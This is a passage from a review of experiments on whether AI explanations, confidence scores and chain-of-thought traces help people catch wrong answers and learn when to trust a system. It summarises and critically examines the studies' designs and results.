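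The experiments tested 731 people on mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time. Its explanation was a line from the start to the chosen exit, and whenever the answer was wrong, the line crossed a wall. In the main comparison, with 340 people, the line made no difference to overreliance in small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25). It did reduce overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50), where checking the answer without the line required a long search.

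Further experiments varied the explanation, from written directions to a line that changed colour after it crossed a wall. Overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check. It also fell when a right answer earned more money.

This is the clearest evidence that an explanation can help people catch wrong answers, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers gave every wrong explanation a flaw that anyone can recognize, a line through a wall. They also predicted an effect in medium mazes but did not find one, so checking may have to be much easier than solving before people bother to check.

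### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to argue once for the right answer and once for the wrong answer to each of 12 factual questions with two possible answers. All of the explanations were therefore post-hoc.

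Each of 308 participants answered eight questions with help from an invented model named Theta. Theta was right half the time, and its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither. The last column of the table averages participants' accuracy when Theta was right and their accuracy when it was wrong.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' accuracy |
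|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so people who saw only the answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources undid most of that drop.

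Sources let a reader check an answer against something other than the model's words. But participants opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases that offered any, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Some of that gap may reflect differences between people who open sources and people who don't.

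Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the stated answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations listed were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, or about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations (p = .002). The contradictions were accidental and occurred in only three questions, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to this gap.

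### Additions to an explanation

If explanations alone don't make people careful enough, adding a warning might help. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people two LSAT questions and two photographs of jars of beans, and asked them to estimate the number of beans in each jar. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. All the advice included an explanation, so the experiment tested additions to explanations and had no group without them.

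With the ordinary advice, people who had first given a different LSAT answer switched to GPT-4o's 66% of the time when it was right and 56% of the time when it was wrong. The explanation had left them barely able to tell the two apart. (This version of the two-part measure also counts wrong advice to people whose own first answer was wrong.) The researchers tried three changes:

- A reminder to verify the advice brought the two rates to 71% and 44%.
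- Highlights on words the model had been unsure of brought them to 52% and 38%.
- Leaving out the answer itself, so that participants had to infer it from the argument, brought them to 58% and 37%.

Highlighting and leaving out the answer made people resist wrong advice more, but also seemed to make them follow right advice less. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of the two rates (p = .04), but not for the jars. Since this was one of 12 such comparisons, it could easily be a chance result. The reminder was the same for every answer, so it could only have prompted people to look harder.

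On the LSAT questions, participants' confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to rely on the AI than after right ones. Bo and colleagues also note that having to answer alone first makes people think. People who start from the AI's answer may therefore accept more errors than these experiments suggest.

### Persuasive explanations

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were meant to be. Their 320 participants used a table of facts to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. GPT-4o gave its prediction alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The text appeared word by word to discourage skimming.

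Accuracy was about the same in all four groups (p = .44). People followed the AI more often when they saw neutral explanations than when they saw only the prediction (p = .03). More persuasive text did not increase reliance further, contrary to the researchers' expectation, perhaps because the extreme versions were unconvincing. In an exploratory analysis, explanations raised acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as acceptance of right ones. Participants who saw only the prediction were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

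### One research team, two opposite results

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Explanations worked well in the experiment with LSAT questions but failed in the two with visual puzzles, in which the solver picks the missing panel that completes a pattern in a grid of shapes.

In the first experiment, 27 master's students worked through up to 16 puzzles, each in three stages. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs, then saw an explanation and could change it again. For half of the session, Claude 3.7 Sonnet provided the answers and written explanations. For the other half, the answers came from DCNet, a neural network trained on such puzzles, and the explanations were heatmaps of the image areas that most affected its answers.

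Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 3.66 to 3.61 after the answer and to 3.81 after the explanation. Only the second change in confidence was significant (p = .010), so the explanations made people more confident without making them more accurate.

The explanations also did not help participants catch errors. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%. With 27 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Participants also saw the explanation only after they had settled on a response to the AI's answer, and they may have been reluctant to change it again. No group took a third look without an explanation, so part of the rise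 in confidence may have come from looking again.

The second experiment gave students everything at once instead of in stages. It split 100 students into five groups of 20 and gave each student ten hard puzzles, six of which the AI answered correctly. Students without AI help solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The groups with help solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. None clearly beat the 60% they would have scored by accepting every AI answer.

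Cohen and colleagues also measured *error recovery*, the share of the AI's wrong answers that students replaced with the right one. Students recovered 16.2% of errors (13 of 80) when they saw written explanations and 37.5% (30 of 80) when they instead saw the probability the model gave to each option. The test across all four groups with AI help fell just short of significance (p = .055), and these two groups saw answers from different models on differently selected puzzles. The result justifies a larger experiment but does not establish that written explanations make errors harder to notice.

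A simple rule did better than any of the groups. It accepted the AI's answer if the AI's top two probabilities were more than 10 percentage points apart, and otherwise kept the student's. Applying the rule afterwards to the answers of the students who had seen probabilities would have raised their accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. Like a competence model, the rule bases trust on the kind of case instead of the individual answer.

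The third experiment gave 80 students ten LSAT questions each, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw ChatGPT-5's explanations, its probabilities, or the expert-written explanations from Bansal and colleagues' earlier work.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
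| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations raised students' accuracy by 24 points over the answer alone, and only the group that saw them did better than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. About 16 points came from students accepting right answers they would otherwise have rejected, and 8 from correcting wrong ones. A general readiness to accept advice can't explain those 8 points. Students still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

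The difference in accuracy is large and has strong statistical support. The evidence on error recovery is weaker because the paper reports the same test statistic for it as for accuracy (22.30), which is probably a copying error. In the puzzle experiment, a slightly larger gap in recovery gave a statistic of only 7.59. The recovery counts still show a difference in the same direction as accuracy, with 38 corrected answers out of 80, compared with 22 for the answer alone.

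The prompt asked ChatGPT-5 to describe each of the four options in a sentence or two and relate it to the question. The resulting explanations covered more than a defence of one answer would, but were much shorter than the reasoning traces shown in other experiments. A student could compare the options and notice that the explanation of a rejected one was more convincing. The benefit may have come from that comparison, but Cohen and colleagues did not test this with a group that saw only an explanation of the chosen answer.

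### Does verifiability explain the pattern?

Fok and Weld's theory would predict several of these results. The line through the maze made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze, and people caught more errors. Sources and visible contradictions also gave people something to check, and they accepted fewer wrong answers. People can't confirm that a student passed from a paragraph about the student's study habits, and in that task explanations only made them follow the AI more.

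The results on visual puzzles are harder to explain. A written reason such as "each row adds one shape" is easy to compare with the grid, yet such reasons didn't help. Cohen and colleagues suggest that turning words into shapes takes effort, which would fit the finding that people checked drawn lines more readily than written directions. But they proposed this after seeing the result, and any explanation that fails to help can be described afterward as too hard to check. A fairer test would be to measure how long people take to check an explanation and how long they take to solve the same case, and then predict where explanations will help.

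The LSAT results raise a similar difficulty. Expert explanations improved accuracy only slightly in both experiments that used them, while ChatGPT-5's explanations improved it greatly on the same kind of question. If verifiability is the reason, it depends on both the task and how an explanation treats the alternative answers.

An explanation that is easy to check helps only people who check it. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a source, and most accepted answers that came with a contradiction. Money may be part of the reason, as it was in the maze experiments. Cohen and colleagues paid 10 shekels for each right answer, while Bo and colleagues' participants could earn a total bonus of at most 26 cents.

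Verifiability also doesn't explain why people accept more answers when given explanations they can't or don't check. The theory needs a second effect to account for this, which is that people find an answer more convincing when it comes with any reason at all. Whether an explanation helps people correct errors would then depend on which effect is stronger, and in these experiments the second effect often was.

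### Why the results don't carry over to later decisions

Some design choices that make these experiments good tests of correction also prevent them from testing calibration. Vasconcelos and colleagues spread the AI's errors evenly over mazes with short, medium and long solutions so that participants wouldn't notice a pattern. They also gave no feedback during the main task, to keep participants' opinions of the AI from changing. A person would need both a pattern in the errors and feedback to learn when the AI is likely to be right.

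Choosing cases to set the AI's accuracy can also mislead participants about how good the AI is. Students who concluded that ChatGPT-5 gets four in ten LSAT questions wrong would have been mistaking a result of how the researchers picked the questions for the model's real error rate. Bo and colleagues' participants answered only two questions of each type, too few to learn much about where GPT-4o fails.

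Both Bansal and colleagues and Marusich and colleagues told participants after every case whether they had been right, so participants could have learned something about when to trust the AI. But each participant received the same kind of help throughout, so we can't use the average results to separate such learning from catching errors one at a time. With the book reviews, participants may have learned to discount an AI that made obvious mistakes, but the results don't show whether the explanations contributed.

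People can also draw the wrong conclusions from an explanation. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked what they thought of its explanations. Nine believed the explanations described more or less faithfully how ChatGPT had reached its answer, often because it laid out steps or cited sources. This belief could change how much they trust its next answer.

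## Experiments in which people read a model's chain of thought

A chain of thought makes a model's answer more accurate, and it can do so even when a person finds it unclear. By contrast, most of the explanations in the previous experiments were designed for a reader.

### What users see

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) uses one integral from an Indian engineering entrance exam to show the three kinds of text that can look like a model's reasoning.

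- The *raw trace* is the full text that the model DeepSeek R1 wrote before answering. It brings up a shortcut, questions it, derives it from scratch and, after reaching the answer, checks the shortcut's conditions again.
- The *summary* is a second model's condensed version of the trace. It keeps the shortcut and the result but drops the doubts and the checks.
- The *justification* is a post-hoc explanation by a third model, which received only the question and R1's answer. It is a tidy proof, but it contains no information about how R1 got there.

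OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show users the raw trace. According to Palod and colleagues, users see what seems to be a summary, though it could also be a justification written afterwards. DeepSeek does show the raw trace. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people found the traces from DeepSeek's R1 harder to follow than summaries or post-hoc explanations of them, even though the raw traces worked better for training other models.

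### Reading a trace to judge an answer

Palod and colleagues tested whether any of these texts help people who can't solve the problem themselves. They recruited high-school graduates, who could follow an argument in physics, chemistry or mathematics but would struggle with the entrance exam. Each person saw eight exam problems with R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

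The experiment had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers, and three also saw a trace, a summary or a justification. The last group saw arguments for and against each answer.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| Raw trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 60.4% |
| Summary | 64.6% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
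| Justification | 75.0% | 58.4% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The third column can be calculated from the other two. Half of the answers were right, so accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted (recall) and the share of wrong answers rejected. The share of wrong answers accepted is therefore 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy, which for the trace is 1 + 0.760 − 1.208 = 0.552. A separate table in the paper gives slightly different figures for this share: 54.2% with the answer alone, 54.0% with the trace and 46.9% with arguments on both sides.

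Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and justifications are "persuasive but not informative", but the trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by at most 2. It did persuade people to accept more answers overall, but if that had been its only effect, acceptance of right and wrong answers would have risen by similar amounts.

In signal detection terms, people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) was about 0.2 with the answer alone, 0.6 with the trace and 0.5 with arguments on both sides. Their bias towards accepting answers (c) was about −0.2 with the answer alone or with arguments on both sides, and about −0.4 with the trace. By these measures, the trace helped people judge answers about as much as the two-sided arguments did, but made them more inclined to accept an answer, whether right or wrong.

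That extra readiness to accept did not lower accuracy here, because half of the answers were wrong. With a more accurate system, it would help. If the AI were right 80% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in this experiment, those reading traces would judge about 70% of answers correctly, compared with 65% for those reading two-sided arguments. The two-sided arguments would be safer where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

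The paper's measure of *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, also fits its conclusion poorly. It was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw only the answer, compared with 41.9% for those who saw the trace and 40.9% for those who saw both sides. Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure for the answer alone to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but all five groups had that limitation.

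These results are all tentative because the groups were small. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements, so chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 14 points between two groups, and more if each person's judgements tend to be similar. Only the increases in acceptance of right answers, from the trace and from the justification, are that large. Two-sided arguments lowered acceptance of wrong answers by six or seven points, which is too small a drop to show that they protect people from errors.

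The "against" arguments were also rather generic. For the integral, which R1 had solved correctly, they listed mistakes someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half. A list like that may make people more careful without pointing them to an actual error.

A larger experiment was less favourable to traces. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people ten LSAT-style reasoning questions. People who saw summaries of GPT-5's reasoning trusted it more than people who saw only its answers, but performed no better. Those who saw full traces performed worse than the answer-only group.

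The result for full traces is hard to interpret. GPT-5's raw trace isn't available, so Fernandes and colleagues used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, for that group. They chose questions on which the two models did equally well, but the models' writing may still have differed in quality. This group also had to press a button to see the final answer. The comparison between GPT-5's answers with and without a summary is easier to interpret and closer to what most users see.

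### Finding the faulty step

A trace might help more if people could find the step where it goes wrong. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested whether 50 participants could do this, using six ways of getting GPT-5 to set out its reasoning. The researchers altered one calculation or premise in some of the solutions, all of which had originally reached the right answer. Participants marked the step they thought was wrong, or chose "no error" or "I cannot determine".

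The formats come from research on prompting. A plain chain of thought works through the problem step by step. *Plan-and-solve* states a plan before carrying it out, and *least-to-most* divides the problem into smaller questions. *Self-consistency* samples several solutions and keeps the most common answer. *Buffer of thoughts* fills in a template from similar problems. The direct answer came from a prompt with no request for reasoning.

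| Format | Altered solutions flagged | Right step marked | False alarms | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 22 of 24 (92%) | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 26 (8%) | 11 |
| Least-to-most | 24 of 26 (92%) | 19 of 21 (90%) | 5 of 24 (21%) | 11 |
| Self-consistency | 43 of 46 (93%) | 30 of 41 (73%) | 13 of 104 (13%) | 0 |
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 (96%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 3 of 24 (13%) | 3 |
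| Plan-and-solve | 23 of 24 (96%) | 12 of 21 (57%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 13 |
| Buffer of thoughts | 26 of 27 (96%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 4 of 23 (17%) | 7 |

The third column counts only responses that marked a particular step in an altered solution. The second and fourth columns also count "I cannot determine" as flagging an error. Five participants saw no difference in how helpful the formats were.

People flagged more than 90% of altered solutions in every format, but they had two advantages that chatbot users normally lack. The question told them to look for an error, and each person saw the same problem in all six formats, so a changed number could stand out against the other versions.

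The formats differed much more in whether people could find the altered step. People nearly always found it in plain chains of thought, but with plan-and-solve they picked another step 9 times out of 21. This may be because a plan and its execution cover the same steps, so a reader could attribute the error to either one.

Participants' preferences didn't match these results well. Least-to-most was most often chosen as the format that best helped people evaluate a solution critically, with 16 votes to 6 for the plain chain, yet it also had the highest rate of false alarms. Lim and colleagues emphasize that contrast, but the difference is only five false alarms against two. The better evidence for a mismatch is that plan-and-solve, which was the most popular format by only two votes, was among the worst for finding the altered step.

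This doesn't mean that structure gets in the way of checking, because each of the six formats came from a different prompt and the solutions differed in wording and length as well as layout. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) kept the reasoning the same and changed only how the screen displayed it. Its 125 participants checked solutions to school maths problems. They judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly when these appeared as ordinary text and 85.6% when an interactive diagram linked each step to the values it used. They were also about seven seconds faster per problem with the diagram. However, nine in ten solutions in the pool contained an error, so the experiment was a weak test of whether diagrams lead people to see errors in correct solutions.

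The errors Lim and colleagues used were visible in the text, but omissions are harder to notice. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one moral judgement about a picture and a short scenario, along with a model's reasoning. Some of the reasoning contained a contradiction or an invented detail, and some left out an important step. Participants reported an error in 69% of the texts with contradictions and 66% of those with invented details, but in only 39% of those with omissions. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound texts.

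Omissions were also the most common fault that Park and colleagues found in the unaltered reasoning of six models that process images and text. These results suggest that many readers would not have noticed the missing amendments in the contract example.

### Whether readers can tell which steps mattered

Someone who finds a faulty step in a chain of thought may want to know whether it caused the wrong answer, because the cause could show what else the system will get wrong. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked whether readers can tell which sentences in a chain of thought influenced later ones. Tests of faithfulness examine the chain of thought itself, not how readers understand it.

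They took traces that DeepSeek R1 and another open model, Qwen3, had written for 15 school maths problems. To see whether an earlier sentence had influenced a later one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept everything else before the later one, and had the model write the later one again. They turned off the randomness in the model's output, so any change had to come from the deletion. If M is the model, q the question and s₁ to sₙ the sentences of the trace, then sentence s_c influenced s_t if

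M(q, s₁ … s_{t−1}) and M(q, s₁ … s_{t−1} without s_c)

differ in meaning.

Eighty graduates then answered 50 questions each. For each question, they saw a marked sentence in a trace and had to pick the only one of four earlier sentences that had influenced it. As a hint, they also saw how the marked sentence would have begun without the influential one. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody scored above 48%, and people who took longer over a question did no better on it. The most popular choice was right on only about 40% of the questions. Participants scored 38% on R1's traces and 21%, below chance, on Qwen3's.

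One of the problems asks how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The marked sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began a different sentence, about what to find first. Deleting the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint made no difference, although that sentence is an obvious choice.

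In this example, the question also gives the length of a sprint, so the model could still find it there after the deletion. So the test misses any sentence whose information the model used but could also get elsewhere. It also counts a sentence that changed only what came next, even if the final answer would have stayed the same. Readers may therefore understand how a model reached its answer better than a score of 29% suggests.

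A reader can check the answer by multiplying 3 × 3 × 60, without knowing any of this. The finding matters more for learning when to trust a model. Suppose the contract system gets a deadline wrong, and its trace contains both a misread date and a doubtful reading of the notice clause. If the clause caused the error but the reviewer blames the date, she will check dates on later contracts and miss the next error.

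She can still build a good competence model without finding the cause of the errors, if she learns which answers were wrong and notices that the errors occur when a certain type of clause is present. The trace could help by drawing her attention to the clause, even if she can't tell which sentence produced the error.

### What readers conclude about the system

Some experiments asked people about the system as well as the answer. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 68 people read a chatbot's answers to factual questions, with reasoning that was either sound or contained a planted flaw. For example, one answer correctly stated that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but the flawed version of its reasoning placed Miami in California before reaching that conclusion.

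People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. Their trust in the system as a whole also fell, from 3.87 to 3.64 on a five-point scale. In the Miami case, anyone who rejected the answer because of the flaw made a mistake, since Miami is not on the West Coast. But those who trusted the system less afterwards may have learned something true about it.

Tone affected people's trust in the system more than flaws in the reasoning did. Sun, Wei and colleagues ended some texts with a sentence expressing certainty and others with one expressing hesitation. Trust averaged 3.95 after the certain ending and 3.55 after the hesitant one. Both endings appeared equally often with sound and flawed reasoning, so tone did not indicate how reliable the system was.

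Park and colleagues asked whether people would trust the system to make similar judgements, a question closer to calibration. A contradiction or an invented detail in the reasoning lowered this trust by about one point on a seven-point scale, and an omission lowered it by about a third of a point. But trust correlated much more strongly with whether people agreed with the verdict (0.82). Agreement may have been the best evidence they had, because moral questions often have no settled answer. On factual questions, readers who trust a system because it agrees with them will learn nothing about the cases where both are wrong.

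People can also feel that they have learned how a system works when they haven't. Palod and colleagues asked participants after each problem whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes for 56.5% of the raw traces and 83% of the justifications, even though the model that wrote the justifications had no access to R1's reasoning.

Reading the reasoning can also make people act less on what they already know about a system's limits. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people make 40 hiring decisions with an AI's advice. For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI saw the same two ratings. For the other 20, participants also saw a third rating, and the researchers told them the AI didn't have it.

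Participants then followed the AI less, as they should have. Agreement with it fell by 11.5 percentage points among people who saw no reasoning, and by about 9 points among those who saw a short or a long version. Accuracy rose by 18.2 points without the reasoning, 16.2 with the short version and 15.0 with the long one. Part of the difference in accuracy gains may come from the first half, when following the AI was usually right and people who saw its reasoning followed it slightly more often. The smaller fall in agreement still suggests that the reasoning made people a little slower to act on a weakness they knew about.

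These experiments were poorly suited to showing whether people can learn a system's weaknesses from its reasoning. Chen, Gao and Liang never told participants whether their decisions were right, because they wanted to prevent learning from affecting the comparison. Park and colleagues showed each participant only one judgement. None of the experiments later had participants judge new answers without the chain of thought.

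Planted errors are useful for studying correction because researchers know where the fault is, but they are poorly suited to testing whether people learn when to trust a model. Lim and colleagues altered a calculation by hand, so even a perfect reader could not have learned from it where GPT-5 tends to go wrong. A test of calibration needs the model's own mistakes, as in Palod and colleagues' experiment, and enough of them to show a pattern.

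Such a test should also compare raw traces with summaries. A raw trace may show the model abandoning several approaches before it settles on an answer. If that happens more often on the kinds of problem the model gets wrong, people who read its traces regularly could learn to be careful with those problems. A summary that leaves out the failed attempts would remove that clue.

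## Experiments on how people learn a system's reliability over repeated use

Several experiments have tracked people over a series of answers from an AI system to see how quickly they learn where it fails and what hinders that learning. Some included no explanations, but they show how much people can learn from results alone, which is the baseline that explanations would have to improve on.

### A game with a known error boundary

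Researchers rarely know a real system's exact error boundary, so they can't say how closely a person's beliefs match it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, avoided this problem by choosing the boundary themselves. Participants played an assembly-line game in which an AI called Marvin labelled each object as defective or not. Players could accept Marvin's label or press a button that computed the correct one. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing.

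The true labels were random, so players could not learn to recognize defective objects. They could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong, which they had to infer from their gains and losses. With these payments, accepting every label makes money only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time.

In the simplest versions, Marvin was wrong about every object with two particular features, such as small circles, and right about all the others. After losing money on a small red circle, one player stopped accepting Marvin's labels for such circles but went on accepting them for small blue ones. She learned to reject those too, then made a mistake on another small red circle. Most of her mistakes came in the first 45 rounds, before she settled on the rule that Marvin failed on small circles of any colour.

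The player had enough evidence to reach a conclusion sooner. If objects differ only in size, colour and shape, an error on a small red circle leaves three possible two-feature rules: small and red, small and round, or red and round. An error on a small blue circle then rules out the two that include red. But the player didn't know that the rule had two features, and she had to remember which objects had gone wrong. An explanation that drew her attention to size and shape could have saved her much of this work.

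Bansal and colleagues varied the boundary across groups of 25 players. Scores were lower when Marvin failed on two separate combinations, such as red squares and small circles. They were also generally lower when objects had more visible features, which is unsurprising because players then have more rules to consider. A single error leaves 15 possible two-feature rules when objects have six features, compared with 3 when they have three.

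Players found randomness harder to deal with. When Marvin was wrong about only 85% or 70% of the objects inside the boundary but never wrong outside it, the share of players who made the best choice still rose towards 100%. When Marvin was wrong about 85% of objects inside the boundary and 15% outside it, that share stayed close to 50% throughout.

The payments may have contributed to this. Accepting a label outside the boundary earned 4 cents when Marvin was never wrong there, but only 1 cent on average when it was wrong 15% of the time, so players had little to gain from learning the rule. But the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who weren't trying, which probably makes the learning look better than it was.

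Real systems usually make some errors on both sides of any boundary a person could describe. The AI in the earlier worked example, for instance, was wrong on 5% of type A cases and 50% of type B cases. A person who knew about this difference would benefit from it, but this game's results suggest that she might struggle to learn it from feedback.

### Updates that break what people have learned

Bansal and colleagues used the same game to test whether a more accurate AI could make its users do worse. Players handled 150 objects. Marvin was right 80% of the time for the first 75, and then an update raised its accuracy to 85%. For one group, the error boundary stayed the same. For another, it shrank, for example from all blue squares to small blue squares, so the update introduced no new errors. For a third group, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously labelled correctly.

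Scores rose after the update that introduced no new errors. After the update that introduced new errors, players scored lower than those whose Marvin had never improved, because they had to learn a new boundary. Their performance later stabilized again.

The payments made such a result likely. A player who knew the boundary perfectly would earn 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it, a gain of only 15 cents over the remaining 75 objects, while accepting a single wrong label cost 16 cents. With a smaller penalty for errors, players might have earned more after the update even while relearning the boundary. The experiment shows that an improvement in accuracy can hurt users, and that the risk is greatest where errors are heavily penalized.

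Developers can reduce the problem when they train the new version. Training normally minimizes a loss L, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answers. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for new errors:

L_c = L + λ · D

Here D is the new model's loss on examples that the old model got right, and zero on all other examples. A larger λ penalizes new errors more heavily. When the researchers retrained their prediction models with this penalty, they could make updates somewhat more compatible with little drop in performance, but high compatibility could require a larger drop.

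Bansal and colleagues also suggest that explanations could help users understand how a model has changed. That would use explanations for calibration, but their experiment didn't include any explanations.

### Learning what an AI's confidence means

Players in the assembly-line game had to work out which features mattered. Many systems provide a simpler clue, a confidence score, though it can be misleading. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers tested whether 200 people could learn to interpret such scores.

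On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence. They judged whether the answer was right and immediately found out. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence meant something different in each. Someone who knew how to interpret that confidence could have judged 97% of the answers correctly.

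| Group | When the AI was probably right | Judged correctly, trials 1–10 | Judged correctly, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Confidence above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Confidence above about 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Confidence above about 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Confidence below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People believed 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers in the first ten trials but only 19% in the last ten. They also became better at recognizing its right answers, so they had not simply become more suspicious.

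Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a small model. Let c be the confidence the AI reports and v the person's own estimate of the chance that the AI is right. The model relates the two through their log-odds:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c))

The log-odds of 50% are zero, and they rise as a probability approaches 100%. The person's baseline trust is b, which raises or lowers v regardless of the confidence the AI reports, and w is how strongly the person responds to differences in that confidence. Someone who took the reported confidence at face value would have b = 0 and w = 1. Someone who ignored it would have w = 0, and someone who thought high confidence was a bad sign would have a negative w.

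After each trial, the person compares her estimate with the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference, δ = g − v, is her prediction error, and she updates both numbers in proportion to it:

b_new = b + α_b · δ

w_new = w + α_w · δ · log(c / (1 − c))

The learning rates α_b and α_w determine how much a single outcome changes her beliefs. The rule is a form of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists developed to explain conditioning.

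Suppose a person starts with the average values from the experiment, b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, and an overconfident AI reports 90% confidence. The log-odds of 90% are about 2.20, so the right-hand side is 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 ≈ 2.12, which gives v ≈ 89%. The AI is wrong, so δ = −0.89. The estimated learning rates for an overconfident AI's errors were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w. Baseline trust therefore falls to 0.60 − 0.46 × 0.89 ≈ 0.19, and sensitivity falls to 0.69 − 0.05 × 0.89 × 2.20 ≈ 0.59.

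After a single confident error, she trusts the AI less at every level of confidence she is likely to see. The next time it reports 90% confidence, she will put its chance of being right at about 82% instead of 89%. If it reports 50%, she will estimate 55% instead of 65%. Had the AI reported only 50% confidence when it made the error, she would have been less surprised, and her baseline trust would have fallen to 0.30 instead of 0.19.

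When the overconfident AI was right, people mainly adjusted w, learning to pay more attention to differences in its confidence. By the end of the experiment, b averaged −1.9 and w was about 2.8. With those values, a person starts to believe the AI when it reports about 66% confidence, which is fairly close to the best cut-off.

The reversed group had more trouble learning, with 44% of participants still judging no more than 60% of answers correctly in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. These non-learners ended with w close to zero, so on average they had stopped treating high confidence as a sign that an answer was right but had not learned to treat it as a sign that the answer was wrong. Those who did learn ended with an average w of −2.15.

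Learning was much easier under these conditions than in normal use. The clue was a single number that separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, and feedback was immediate. Someone looking for such a clue in a chain of thought would first have to notice it among a lot of other text, then find out which answers were wrong.

Feedback doesn't always visibly change people's beliefs. *The Belief Update Gate* reports a new analysis of 7,200 decisions by 240 people, who used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each decision they learned whether the AI had been right, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future. The rating didn't change in 67.3% of cases.

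This may look like a failure to learn, but often little change was called for. The analysis compares people with a Bayesian benchmark, which sets the new belief after c right answers and f wrong ones at

(S · p + c) / (S + c + f),

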